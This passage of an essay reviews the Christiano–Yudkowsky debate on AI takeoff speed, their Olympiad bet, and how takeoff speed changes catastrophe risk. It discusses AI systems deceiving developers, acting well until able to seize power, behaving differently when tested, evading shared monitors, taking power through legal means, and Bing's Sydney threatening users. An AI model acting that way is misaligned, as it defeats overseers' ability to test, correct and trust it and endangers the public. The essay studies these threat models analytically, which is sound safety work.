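Christiano expects AI to speed up AI research gradually. At some point people and AI together will make progress twice as fast as people would alone. The speed might double again after another six months, then after three more, and so on. If the first doubling takes 12 months and the pattern continues without limit, all the doublings fit into two years, because 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 and so on never exceeds 24. So his continuous picture can still include an intelligence explosion that is very quick in calendar time. Unlike Yudkowsky's picture, it includes a year or so near the start when AI is plainly speeding up research but people still do a large part of the work.

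Yudkowsky objected that feedback loops don't develop so gradually, again citing the threshold in a nuclear chain reaction. He also pointed out that humans went from mediocre at improving their own thinking to building AI in about 10,000 years, a very short time for evolution. By analogy, an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might appear only a month, or an hour, before one that is great at it.

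Christiano asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its ability in ten seconds. He argued that if AI's contribution grows smoothly, it should overtake human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, and that their doubling time is closer to a year. Yudkowsky had no answer in those terms because he doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI research. He asked when exactly in prehistory human intelligence had been as fast as evolution. Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls. Yudkowsky thought this would be interesting but not obviously relevant to anything important.

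Christiano's position was less fixed than the label "slow takeoff" suggests. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people were at first unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day became willing. He also said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if spending on research and development jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. Rules that hold AI back could therefore make the takeoff more abrupt if they ended all at once.

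### Ordinary technologies and nuclear weapons

On September 21, Christiano summed up the dispute by comparing AI to past technologies. He expected it to be like early computers, semiconductors, airplanes, cars, solar panels or genome sequencing, and took Yudkowsky to be saying that it would be like nuclear weapons. In a discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he argued that inventions start small, and that by the time they matter a great deal they have become industries, with many people making steady improvements. The first airplane was a sharp break, but airplanes had to improve a lot before they mattered, and even the atomic bomb took years and tens of billions of dollars to develop.

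Yudkowsky answered that he could just as well point to the first airplane as to the bomb. He was thinking of a single device that operates entirely outside the economy, and Christiano of industries that contribute to it. Yudkowsky also said he was far more worried about AI than about coal or nuclear weapons because he expected AI to be different. Christiano accepted this as a description of Yudkowsky's view but complained that the view produced no short-term predictions.

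Yudkowsky and Christiano tested their views on the game of Go, where DeepMind's programs had beaten the best humans. Christiano first estimated that AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo, was about five or six years ahead of the earlier trend. After Yudkowsky questioned the unit he was using, he recalculated in Elo points, the usual measure of playing strength. Go programs had been gaining perhaps 200 points a year, and AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above a program from 2012. That was 16 years' worth of progress in about five years, or 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano reduced this to about ten because hardware had improved and self-play tends to inflate ratings. He agreed that ten was a lot more than five, but he didn't think it counted against his view of takeoff, because hardly anyone had invested in Go before DeepMind did.

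Yudkowsky and Christiano had a similar argument in November over EfficientZero, a system that learned to play Atari video games from about two hours of play. Yudkowsky first said that the result, if the reports were true, falsified Christiano's view. By an outside estimate, the previous best method from DeepMind needed about four times as much play to do equally well. The two then disagreed about how surprising that was. Christiano guessed that the last two years had brought gains of about fourfold and twofold, so he did not find another fourfold gain shocking. He also said that few people had been working on the problem. He would have given such a success a 10 to 20 percent chance if DeepMind had recently put in a similar effort and failed.

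Yudkowsky argued that if this defense allows big jumps wherever few people are working, Christiano has to assume that the research leading to world-changing AI won't happen in a field like that. Christiano agreed that his view depends on something like this, and expected far more work to go into that research than had gone into the language models of 2021. A big commercial application that came from a clever idea in an uncrowded field would seriously challenge his view. For example, he would be really surprised if the Atari paper turned out to be crucial to making robots work.

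In the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano's first debate, the forecaster Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was only a year or two ahead of the trend on a standard test of predicting text. The writer Gwern replied that nobody had used that trend to predict which new abilities would appear, such as learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. These points can both be true, but people in 2021 mostly didn't know where on the trend dangerous abilities would appear, and without that knowledge a smooth trend isn't reassuring.

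### The search for bets

Yudkowsky repeatedly said that AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, had surprised people with Christiano's view. Christiano thought this was easy to say afterwards, and offered to bet on any question about AI, science or technology. They had great trouble finding a question to bet on. In the comments, Yudkowsky described his own scenario as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", and until then both men would forecast by extrapolating the same trends.

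Yudkowsky and Christiano recorded some informal predictions. Christiano thought that Nvidia, whose chips train most AI systems, couldn't keep selling them for ten times what they cost to make, and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. He had already lost a similar bet with his own money over the previous year, when his semiconductor shares rose 50 percent and Nvidia's rose 70 percent. His prediction failed badly, and in 2024 Nvidia became for a time the most valuable company in the world. This doesn't count in Yudkowsky's favor, because he said he had no counterprediction.

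Christiano guessed that revenue from AI coding tools would start below $10 million a year and double every year. Even starting from $10 million in 2021, revenue would reach only $320 million in 2026 at that rate, and these tools now earn far more. Yudkowsky had said he would have no right to be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two. Christiano's guess was too low, but revenue can exceed a forecast and still grow smoothly, so this doesn't settle which of them understood the process better.

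Investment has been closer to what Christiano expected. He predicted that people would spend hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually trillions, on automating AI research well before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Trillions haven't been spent in the way Christiano described, but companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI. That looks more like the crowded industry he had in mind than what Yudkowsky seems to have expected.

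Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed most clearly about economic growth. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any AI catastrophe, while Yudkowsky thought this would be hard. A later reply beneath *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, apparently from Christiano, gave a more exact version, with a 25 percent chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10 percent before 2045. Yudkowsky could win early only if the end of the world was close enough to rule out four such years, which would leave him little time to benefit from winning.

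Yudkowsky had suggested other events that he thought were more likely if Christiano's view was right than if his own was, such as ordinary good programmers earning $10 million a year, or a company spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano rejected both, at least for the period before people have to face the danger from AI. After months of argument, each man still misjudged what the other expected.

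### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano finally found a disagreement over the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest in which top school students try to solve six problems. In November 2021, Christiano put the chance of an AI winning a gold medal at about 1 percent by 2024 and under 4 percent by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16 percent by the end of 2025, and added that hearing Christiano's number had already made him less sure. Christiano then looked through past contests, found that solving four problems was enough for gold more often than he had remembered, and raised his own estimate to 8 percent.

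Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, published the terms in early 2022 and worked out in advance how much credit each of them would deserve. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would have given the outcome twice the probability that Christiano did. Forecasters can measure this in bits, where one bit is a factor of two:

log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit for Yudkowsky

If no AI won gold, Christiano would have given the outcome 92 percent and Yudkowsky 84, so he would earn much less:

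log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits for Christiano

By this rule, someone who at first trusted the two men equally would trust Yudkowsky twice as much after a gold medal. Christiano originally wrote this himself. When a reader objected that neither man had thought very hard about the question, Christiano moved the remark to a footnote and agreed that not updating much would be reasonable.

AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) in July 2025. OpenAI's model worked under the same rules as the students, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or the internet, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that OpenAI's model and a Google DeepMind system each scored 35 out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing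 the sixth. A reader of the bet later wrote that a prediction market on the same question had been decided in favor of a gold medal, with Christiano's confirmation.

Christiano had also given only a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of these contests by 2025. Neither system solved the hardest problem of 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* gives this as a reason not to read much into the medals. Publicly available models could already solve some problems of medium difficulty, so the experimental ones could show little advance without solving the hardest. Yudkowsky won the bet, but he could easily have lost it if the contest had included a different mix of problems.

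### Christiano's probability of a fast takeoff

In a comment on the conversations, Christiano, the best-known defender of a slow takeoff, gave a probability of about 30 percent to a fast takeoff as defined by his own doubling test. He gave 10 to 20 percent to the crazier kind of world that Yudkowsky imagines. These are probabilities of how AI will develop, not of catastrophe, but any overall estimate of catastrophe that he bases on them includes a substantial chance of a fast takeoff.

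As part of the Olympiad bet, Christiano wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30 percent to 50 percent. That would move the odds from 7 to 3 against to even, a factor of about 2.3, which is close to the factor of two that Yudkowsky earned by winning. Christiano thought an early gold would suggest that progress depends more on how hard people try and what they choose to work on than on gradually building larger models. If so, a sudden burst of effort could bring sudden progress.

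He also listed limits on what the bet could show. Theorem proving had attracted little investment, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about progress in crowded fields. There was almost no trend to extrapolate, and he had never worked in the area. These cautions are hard to reconcile with a 20-point change in his probability of a hard takeoff, because crowded fields are where he expects the important progress to be smooth. He wrote the rule three years before the result and included a "maybe," so we can't infer from his losing the bet that he now puts the probability at 50 percent.

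Even if he does, the effect on his estimate of catastrophe depends on how much more dangerous he thinks a fast takeoff is than a slow one. As a hypothetical example, if he thought catastrophe was 30 percentage points more likely after a fast takeoff, the change from 30 to 50 percent would add 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 points. If he thought it was only 5 points more likely, the change would add 1 point.

### Estimates of catastrophe before and after

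Yudkowsky's and Christiano's remarks suggest that neither expected the takeoff debate to settle how dangerous AI is. On September 21, Yudkowsky asked whether Christiano was more worried about AI than about bioengineering. Christiano said yes, partly because alignment is a problem whatever the takeoff speed, and he called the danger "nearly totally orthogonal to takeoff speed". He made one exception, saying that a fast takeoff makes it more useful to prepare in advance. His remark concerned the basic reason for worrying about AI, and it does not show that he gave both kinds of takeoff the same risk. Someone can think that misaligned AI is dangerous at any speed and still think it more dangerous at high speed.

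Yudkowsky gave speed a larger part in the danger. He attributed much of the danger to AI that hits harder and faster than anything before and becomes too strong for people to adjust. But he concluded that everyone would still die even if he lost the argument about economic growth and AI doubled world output over four years before the dangerous kind arrived, as Christiano's test requires.

The table lists what four of the participants said about catastrophe at different times.

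| Person | Date | Statement about catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | September 2021 | More worried about AI than about bioengineering; no percentage |
| Christiano | April 2023 | 22% for AI takeover, 46% for any irreversibly ruined future |
| Yudkowsky | Early September 2021, before the takeoff debate | The situation looks "incredibly grim" |
| Yudkowsky | Listed in 2026 | Above 95% |
| Shah | 2019 | 10% that AI is not safe without additional intervention |
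| Shah | Early 2022 | Far above zero; no percentage |
| Shah | December 2025 | Plausible, but no compelling argument that it happens by default |
| Soares | Early 2022 | Happens by default if AI development goes on as it is |
| Soares | 2025 | Near certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods |

Subtracting one row from another doesn't give the effect of the debate. Shah's 2019 figure and his later remarks are about different questions. Christiano gave his percentages a year and a half after the debate, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in between. Yudkowsky already thought in early September that survival would take something like a miracle, so there was little room for the debate to make him more pessimistic. Ngo and Cotra took part in the series but gave no probability of catastrophe in the exchanges described here, so there is no starting point to compare a later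 figure with.

*Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* (Bensinger, 2022), the open discussion that closed the series on February 28, 2022, invited readers to question the participants, and several of them answered at length. It is the best place to look for a change of mind, but it is hard to find anyone there who reports a changed probability of a fast takeoff or of catastrophe. A reader quoted Ngo's verdict that Yudkowsky's core intuitions about intelligence were not too implausible but could not justify how heavily he relied on them. Christiano was still skeptical of the way Yudkowsky thinks about the future and felt that Yudkowsky was overselling it. Shah said he usually didn't agree with Yudkowsky's diagnosis of what was wrong with a proposal.

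One reader asked what the conversations were for, since nearly everyone involved already put the chance of disaster above 5 percent. Bensinger, who works at MIRI, replied that it was more useful for the participants to understand each other's views of how the world works, and bring those views closer together, than to agree on a probability of doom. So they may have had little reason to announce new estimates even if theirs had changed.

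Shah said his own number depends mainly on how strong human oversight has to be before a trained AI does what its overseers intended, and on whether the people training powerful systems will have oversight that strong. This is a question about alignment difficulty. Barnett also asked how researchers' plans would change if takeoff turned out half as fast as they expected. Shah answered that if this meant halving the peak rate of economic growth, he would change nothing, because everything relevant would have happened well before the peak. That answer was about his research plans and the end of a takeoff, and more time at the beginning might matter much more.

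A reader of the first debate also surveyed 35 people on whether they leaned toward Christiano or Yudkowsky before and after reading it. The survey measured agreement with a person, so it can't show whether anyone's probability estimates moved. The respondents were also self-selected, having chosen to read a very long transcript and then the comments. One of them wrote that the post was too confusing to change their mind either way.

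This evidence therefore doesn't show that the exchange changed anyone's estimate of catastrophe. Some participants may still have changed their minds. People often revise their views slowly and in private, and few of the participants had published an earlier estimate that would reveal a change.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published estimates before and after the debate. In April 2021, his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent. In May 2022, he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. Given the timing, the debate could have influenced him, but he gave no reason for the increase in the note. MIRI's views could also have reached him more directly. Between September 2 and 13, 2021, Soares wrote detailed comments on the report, setting out the MIRI leadership's views on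 catastrophe and on when powerful AI will arrive. MIRI lists these comments as background to the conversations. Soares finished them the day before Yudkowsky and Christiano began to argue about takeoff.

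## Why takeoff speed would change the risk

A fast takeoff is dangerous mainly because it leaves people too little time to protect themselves. In its review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Lawfare names three questions the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman AI.

If takeoff is slow, people could have years to test weaker systems before superhuman AI arrives. During that time, accidents could alert them to the danger, and AI at about human level could help them. Governments would have longer to react, and one AI would be less likely to get far ahead of the rest. Each of these effects lowers the risk only if some further condition holds.

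### Testing on weaker systems

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), Shah was optimistic mainly because he expected people to notice and stop misaligned AI before the damage became permanent. He argued that if AI develops gradually, systems will fail in ways that people survive before they can fail in ways that kill everyone. He expected developers to learn from these failures and fix the cause, instead of hiding the symptom and releasing the system again.

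Shah knew that some people would reject that last step, and offered fairness as an example. Once someone noticed that AI systems were not particularly fair, researchers did a great deal of work on fairness. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. The example shows that researchers respond to a visible fault, but it gives less support to the rest of his case. Research on a fault doesn't always fix it, and it would be too dangerous to keep using an AI that might take over while others studied its faults. Shah thought companies would be more careful in that case, since extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else. He also said that historical studies of how AI researchers handle problems could change his mind.

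He thought that AI could hardly cause extinction without deceiving people, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an AI deceiving people before then. He admitted that he had no particular argument against the possibility that developers would mistake early deception for an ordinary error. Carlsmith's 2021 report gives a reason why early deception might be rare. An AI may need much the same understanding to see why power is useful as to see why it should avoid getting caught. If so, the period of clumsy, obvious attempts might be short, even if AI in general improves gradually.

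Speaking to 80,000 Hours in December 2025, Shah put more emphasis on what early testing can't settle. He still expected developers to see many of the problems in advance and to get better at handling them by experimenting, for example with ways to oversee an AI smarter than its overseers. But the methods have to keep working once AI is strong enough to take over, and a misaligned AI might behave well until then. Shah also took little comfort from the success of alignment methods on the models of the time. He had always worried about AI whose reasoning people can't follow, and those models weren't capable enough to pose that problem.

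Google DeepMind's plan, as Shah described it, is to look between three months and five years ahead, prepare for the problems likely to arise in that time, and slow down, pause or talk to governments if the company isn't ready. He thinks it would be hubris to claim to have found every problem with superintelligence in advance. The plan depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. In an intelligence explosion, five years' worth of ordinary progress might take a few months, and the company would have to prepare for all of it in those months.

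Models' behavior may also change abruptly even if their abilities improve smoothly. Shah told Wiblin that the tendency to do bad things could change significantly from one model to the next, because small changes late in training can have big effects. A company could therefore have years of good experience with its models and then release a slightly more capable one that behaves much worse. The extra time a slower takeoff gives developers helps only if they keep testing each new model.

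### The first critical try

In August 2025, a long dispute about this began in the comments on *The Problem*, MIRI's introduction to AI risk. *The Problem* argues that many alignment problems don't appear in AI that is too weak to be dangerous, so people will have to solve them on the "first critical try". It compares testing an AI to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to see whether they would abuse real power. An AI that wants power can act nice until it has a real chance to seize it.

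The dispute started with a different claim in the essay, that AI vastly outperforms people at a task almost as soon as it can do the task at all. Ryan Greenblatt, who works with Shlegeris at Redwood Research, replied that this seemed false for chess, mathematics, essay writing and programming. Shlegeris added that if AI stays near human level for several years, superintelligence will arrive in a world very different from today's, and that the essay's argument leaves out those years. When one of the essay's contributors asked whether a three-year window would really change the conclusion, Shlegeris thought it would.

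Yudkowsky argued that gradual progress does not remove the problem of the first critical try. He compared the situation to a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. Whatever the citizens learn from the baby dragon has to work on the adult the first time. That remains true even if the dragon takes a decade to mature instead of a day, or if there are a hundred dragons with different owners.

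Shlegeris agreed that no plan can avoid all risk at that step. But Yudkowsky claimed that the plan will probably fail, and Shlegeris said that a difference between two situations isn't enough to show this. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia, even though the two places differ. To show that a safety method will fail on powerful AI, one has to say which difference would make it fail.

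Another commenter suggested a comparison with a satellite. Suppose the satellite runs different software in "test mode" and "launch mode", and the law allows engineers to test it only in test mode. However many faults they fix, they won't know what will happen after launch. An AI that can tell whether it has a real opportunity to take over poses the same problem. This comparison is stronger than the dragon because it explains why good test results might be misleading. But it is alarming only if the AI would behave differently when given the chance, which usually means that it already has goals its makers didn't intend. Shlegeris accepted that the step would be frightening if the AI were working against its makers, and said the aim should be to reach it with AI that isn't.

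Shlegeris separated the level of ability at which AI would start plotting against people from the level at which a plot would succeed. If plotting starts well before it could succeed, researchers can catch weak systems at it and test remedies. If it starts well after AI has become better than people at everything, people will for a while have very capable AI that isn't plotting and can help them. The worst case is that the two levels are close together. Shlegeris saw no strong reason to expect this, since individual humans are smart enough to plot against others but usually not to overpower humanity.

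This reply depends on takeoff speed, as Shlegeris acknowledged. If progress is fast enough, two levels that are far apart in ability can be only weeks apart. The reply has a weakness even when there is plenty of time. The commenter with the satellite pointed out that if the AI caught plotting is far weaker than the AI that could win, remedies developed on the weaker AI must also work on the stronger one. If plotting appears earlier, researchers have more time, but the AI they study is less like the one they are worried about.

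Yudkowsky also gave an example in which two dozen things change between the conditions where people can observe a failure and those where a failure kills them. People see early signs of 12 changes, think of another 6 on their own, and miss the last 6. The 6 they miss make a third of their solutions fail, and everyone dies. Shlegeris doubted that so many changes would happen at once, because machine learning doesn't normally have lots of big jumps. Another participant thought that if progress is gradual, the changes should mostly come one at a time.

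The illustration also assumes that people need all their solutions to work. Suppose there are three safeguards that fail independently, and each has a two-thirds chance of working. If people need all three, the chance of success is 8/27, or about 30 percent. If any one is enough, it is 26/27, or about 96 percent. One commenter argued that one is enough when the safeguards are monitors that watch an AI for dangerous plans, since the AI would have to get past every monitor. But an AI that understands how the monitors work might get past all of them in the same way. If they always fail together, the chance of success is two-thirds, the same as with one monitor.

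Yudkowsky's argument shows that a slow takeoff still leaves a step that nobody can fully test in advance, but it does little to establish how likely that step is to go wrong. Shlegeris's reply doesn't show that the danger is small. He said his arguments were not very robust. They were also about what careful developers could learn, and he expected real companies to be far more reckless. Yudkowsky answered that what people could have discovered doesn't matter if they don't discover it, so by then they were arguing partly about how companies behave.

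Yudkowsky and Soares concede, in a passage quoted in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, that engineers sometimes get things right on the first try, as with space probes, if they have robust tools and strong theories. They think AI researchers have neither. But researchers might develop better theories if they had more time, so a slower takeoff could reduce the risk. There is little sign of such theories yet. In June 2026, the researcher behind a new nonprofit called Resolution told Reed, a podcast host, that AI companies' plans for controlling superintelligence could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will.

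### Warning shots

A warning shot is a serious AI failure that visibly harms people but leaves them able to respond. A slower takeoff allows more time for one because AI spends longer able to do great damage but not yet able to defeat everyone. This helps only if such a failure happens during that period and people recognize its cause and act on it.

Soares doubted all of this in his 2021 comments on Carlsmith's report. He thought few AI systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone. His rough analogy was that a million hours of work by fourteen-year-olds might be enough for a task on which a million hours by six-year-olds would be useless. In his view, developers who had spent all their time getting AI from the level of a rat to that of a monkey might then pass the crucial threshold in a weekend.

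A slower takeoff would help less if Soares is right about how narrow this range is. Suppose, for example, that the range covers 1 percent of the ability AI gains during a takeoff, and that AI gains ability at a steady rate. AI would then spend one day in the range during a 100-day takeoff and about five weeks during a ten-year takeoff. Five weeks would be long enough for an accident to happen, but too short for the world to agree on a response.

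Carlsmith was sympathetic and already considering whether he had underestimated the link between these two kinds of ability. But he didn't expect dangerous abilities to appear fully formed, and like Christiano, he pointed to the gradual improvement of early airplanes. An AI that could almost build nanotechnology might already be able to do a lot.

Soares also doubted that people would learn from an AI disaster. He called COVID-19 a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't stop gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. He thought that research had only a handful of academics behind it, while AI had enormous business interests. He expected people to respond to an AI disaster by saying that the system made its mistake because it was too stupid, and then building a smarter one.

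Carlsmith found the COVID example fairly compelling, but he noted that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl provoked a very strong reaction against nuclear power even though they did far less damage than the pandemic. He imagined an AI that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon. It kills 50 million people before others stop it, perhaps by turning off the entire internet. He thought such an attack could lead to research bans, and even to countries threatening to bomb each other's largest computing centers.

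These precedents differ in how obvious the cause was. A reactor had clearly failed at Chernobyl, while people still argue about whether research played any part in COVID. An AI disaster would probably have more effect if the AI had plainly acted on its own than if people could blame a careless user or a hostile government. Carlsmith's imagined attack would be hard to ignore, but it is an extreme case, and a milder warning might be easy to explain away.

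Carlsmith is cautious about relying on warnings in a slow takeoff. He counts even an AI lying or trying to escape from a test as a warning. Developers who punish an AI for lying may only teach it to avoid lies that they can detect. More capable systems are also better at predicting what people will notice, so warnings could become rarer without any improvement in alignment, and developers could mistake this for success. Even when everyone understands a problem, some people may carry on for profit or power. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which has kept getting worse even though the first calculations of the greenhouse effect date from 1896 and scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s.

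### Public and government reaction

With a slower takeoff, the public would see more of what AI can do before its abilities become overwhelming, and governments would have longer to pass laws, set up inspections and negotiate with each other. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that an intelligence explosion would force decisions much faster than human institutions are designed to make them, with no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

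A takeoff could be slow enough for technical safety work but still too fast for governments. Researchers could use an extra six months immediately, while a legislature might spend that time on procedural decisions, such as which committee should hold hearings. Shah told Wiblin that he thinks AI that speeds up work on capabilities should speed up alignment research about as much, but that governance might fall behind. Governing takes different skills, which the AI may not have, and people who work on governance may not want to use AI to work faster.

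People also have to react before the danger is obvious. Yudkowsky and Soares, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, give the example of bacteria that double every hour. The colony takes a day or two to become visible, and then only a few hours to cover the dish. If the bacteria doubled more slowly, people would have more time after the colony appeared, but most of the total time would still have passed before anyone noticed it.

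Carlsmith and Soares disagree about how well people would use the time a slower takeoff would give them. Soares expects people to bumble around, as in *Catch-22*, more than carry out a well-defined mission, as in *Saving Private Ryan*. Carlsmith is less pessimistic. He expects that if the head of an AI company saw an AI drawing up a plan to kill everyone, they would do much more than order it retrained. He also notes that some kinds of incompetence could help. People are often suspicious of new technology and overreact to small accidents, and with AI this might prevent a larger one.

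### Help from human-level AI

If AI stays near human level for a while, researchers can study it, put it to work on alignment, and give it jobs that they wouldn't trust to a superintelligence. Greenblatt estimated how much work this might produce by imagining a company with AI systems that are better at research than the top human experts and almost perfectly aligned with what the company wants. Each system runs at 50 times human speed, and together they do about 3 million years' worth of human work per year. The company assigns 20 percent of them to safety.

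About 12,000 AI researchers would be working on safety at any time. At 50 times human speed, two months of their work would equal about eight years of work by 10,000 human experts, and six months would equal about 25 years. Greenblatt stressed that these numbers are very uncertain. He thought things would probably go well from there unless takeoff is very fast or alignment is very hard, for example because it needs experiments that use a lot of computing power.

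The estimate shows that even a few months could contain a huge amount of research, but it assumes AI already aligned well enough to do its best on work that people find hard to check. Greenblatt's debate opponent from MIRI objected that this assumes much of what Greenblatt needed to show. Greenblatt replied that aligning AI at about human level is easier than aligning a superintelligence, because researchers can make several attempts and learn from each one. He agreed that they might fail even at this.

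The MIRI side also doubted that AI would help safety research as much as capabilities research, and thought safety might always be at a disadvantage. Shah disagrees because he thinks the two kinds of research will look very similar by the time AI can automate them. Even if he is right, speeding up both equally doesn't give safety a lead. In Greenblatt's example, four fifths of the AI researchers are making AI more capable while the rest try to keep it safe. The company could change the split, or stop improving its AI for a few months, but it would need a large enough lead over its rivals to feel able to.

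Carlsmith's report points out that asking aligned AI what to do next might not work. If the AI has no good plan either, people may build a more capable one and ask again, until they reach the limit of what they can keep safe. Shlegeris says Yudkowsky thinks even ten years with human-level AI wouldn't be enough. Another participant thought Yudkowsky would consider the odds noticeably better in that case but still think failure more likely, because he expects companies not to do the necessary work and thinks part of the problem is a kind of philosophy they aren't pursuing.

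### Many systems instead of one

In a fast takeoff, the first AI to pull ahead might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone could respond. If progress is slower, rivals are more likely to have systems that are nearly as good. Other systems can then help contain one that misbehaves, and developers can fix the next version, so no single release has to be perfect. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened some of its users, a failure that developers could correct later.

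Competition between AI systems helps people only if some of the systems are on people's side, or if the systems keep each other in check in ways that also protect people. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed Carlsmith's report, expected competition to provide much of this protection. A reader of *The Problem* argued similarly that markets and institutions run the world, and that a firm can serve people well even if nobody in it intends to. One reply was that most of the AI systems might be copies of a few models, and copies that share a goal have no reason to compete. Another was that AI systems much smarter than people could take everything from people legally, through contracts, advertising and lobbying.

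A slower takeoff makes a sudden coup by one AI less likely, but it offers much less protection against many misaligned systems doing most of the important work. Carlsmith illustrates this with chimpanzees, which have no power over what humans do to them even though no single person or government rules the world.

### How a slower takeoff could add risk

Shah described how people could lose control to AI without being deceived. They might hand more and more of the economy to AI because it does the work better, until they have little say in how the world is run. This takes time, so it is more likely in a slow takeoff. Carlsmith explains why people might go along with it even if they knew the risk. He imagines scientists breeding chimpanzees that are smarter than humans and will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. Anyone who refused their help would lose to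 rivals who accepted it, and the chimpanzees would gradually gain influence. In a slow takeoff, AI would be useful enough to put anyone who refused it at a disadvantage for years before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

Human-level AI may also be dangerous in its own right. Shlegeris thinks people can probably control it, but they would still have to manage that risk and then deal with superintelligence. A slower takeoff would also leave more time for the wars that Christiano's estimates allow for.

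Expecting a slow takeoff can be dangerous too. In an online AI safety discussion, one participant imagined a company, OpenSoft, that builds a much better AI than any before. MIRI warns that the AI may be deceiving its makers and could take over. The company replies that progress is gradual and there have been no warning shots, so any problem will be minor, and it releases the AI. Another participant, who expected gradual progress himself, thought this was quite likely to happen and said he would probably make similar arguments. The company's reasoning may be sound if takeoff is slow, but it would lead to disaster if AI progress suddenly sped up.

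Because of these dangers, more time isn't always better. Suppose, as an invented example, that superintelligence would carry a 40 percent risk of catastrophe if it arrived immediately, and that each year of preparation cuts this risk by a fifth. Suppose also that each year of waiting, with human-level AI already in use, carries its own 3 percent risk.

| Years between human-level AI and superintelligence | Risk while waiting | Risk from superintelligence, if people get that far | Total risk |
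|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 9% | 20% | 27% |
| 5 | 14% | 13% | 25% |
| 10 | 26% | 4% | 29% |
| 20 | 46% | 0.5% | 46% |

In this example, a five-year gap is much safer than no gap, but a twenty-year gap is riskier than none. The best length depends entirely on the two assumed rates, whose true values nobody knows. If each year of waiting carried only a 0.5 percent risk, a twenty-year gap would be far safer than a five-year one.

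### The same problem with less time

Takeoff speed and alignment difficulty are separate questions, but the risk depends on the two together. In his comments to Carlsmith, Soares wrote that he expected alignment to be too hard to solve between the moment one team has sufficiently capable AI and the moment somebody uses such AI recklessly, though he didn't expect it to be harder than any technical problem people have faced before. Yudkowsky takes a similar view in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He lists problems that he says people aren't on course to solve in time and on the first critical try, whereas scientists usually have as much time and as many attempts as they need. He says he isn't calling these problems impossible in principle.

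The effect of takeoff speed therefore depends on how hard someone thinks alignment is. Suppose a fast takeoff leaves six months for useful work on alignment, a slow one leaves five years, and catastrophe follows if the work takes longer than the time available. The table shows three invented forecasters with different views of how long the work will take.

| Forecaster | Under 6 months | 6 months to 5 years | Over 5 years | Catastrophe if fast | Catastrophe if slow |
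|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks alignment is easy | 90% | 7% | 3% | 10% | 3% |
| Is unsure | 35% | 45% | 20% | 65% | 20% |
| Thinks alignment is very hard | 3% | 7% | 90% | 97% | 90% |

The difference in risk between a fast and a slow takeoff is 45 percentage points for the forecaster who is unsure, and only 7 points for each of the others. This difference equals the probability that the work takes between six months and five years, because the extra time changes the outcome only in that case. Someone who is nearly certain that alignment is easy, or that it is hopeless, can reasonably say that speed makes little difference. Yudkowsky and Soares stress how little time there is, but also say that a slow takeoff would end the same way. These claims are consistent if they think the problem would take much longer to solve than even a slow takeoff allows.

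Research progress depends on more than calendar time. If Greenblatt's numbers are right, six months with fast AI researchers could be enough to solve a problem that mostly needs thought. They would help less with a problem that needs long experiments or careful checking by people, because running the AI faster doesn't speed those up as much. Extra time can give researchers more practice before they reach the point where a mistake would kill everyone, but it can't give them a second attempt after such a mistake.

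Alignment difficulty can also affect takeoff speed. Carlsmith notes that AI has to be aligned to some degree before it is useful or profitable. If misalignment makes products visibly unreliable, they will be harder to sell, and companies may have to fix them before moving on, which would slow the takeoff. But misaligned AI that behaves well whenever people are checking will sell just as well as aligned AI, so its makers will have no commercial reason to slow down.

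## Splitting the gap between two estimates premise by premise

Readers can't separate people's views on takeoff from their views on alignment by comparing only their overall estimates. But if two people have estimated the probability of each step in the same argument, readers can divide the gap between their totals among the steps. Joe Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI and the reviews of it include such estimates.

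### Six premises

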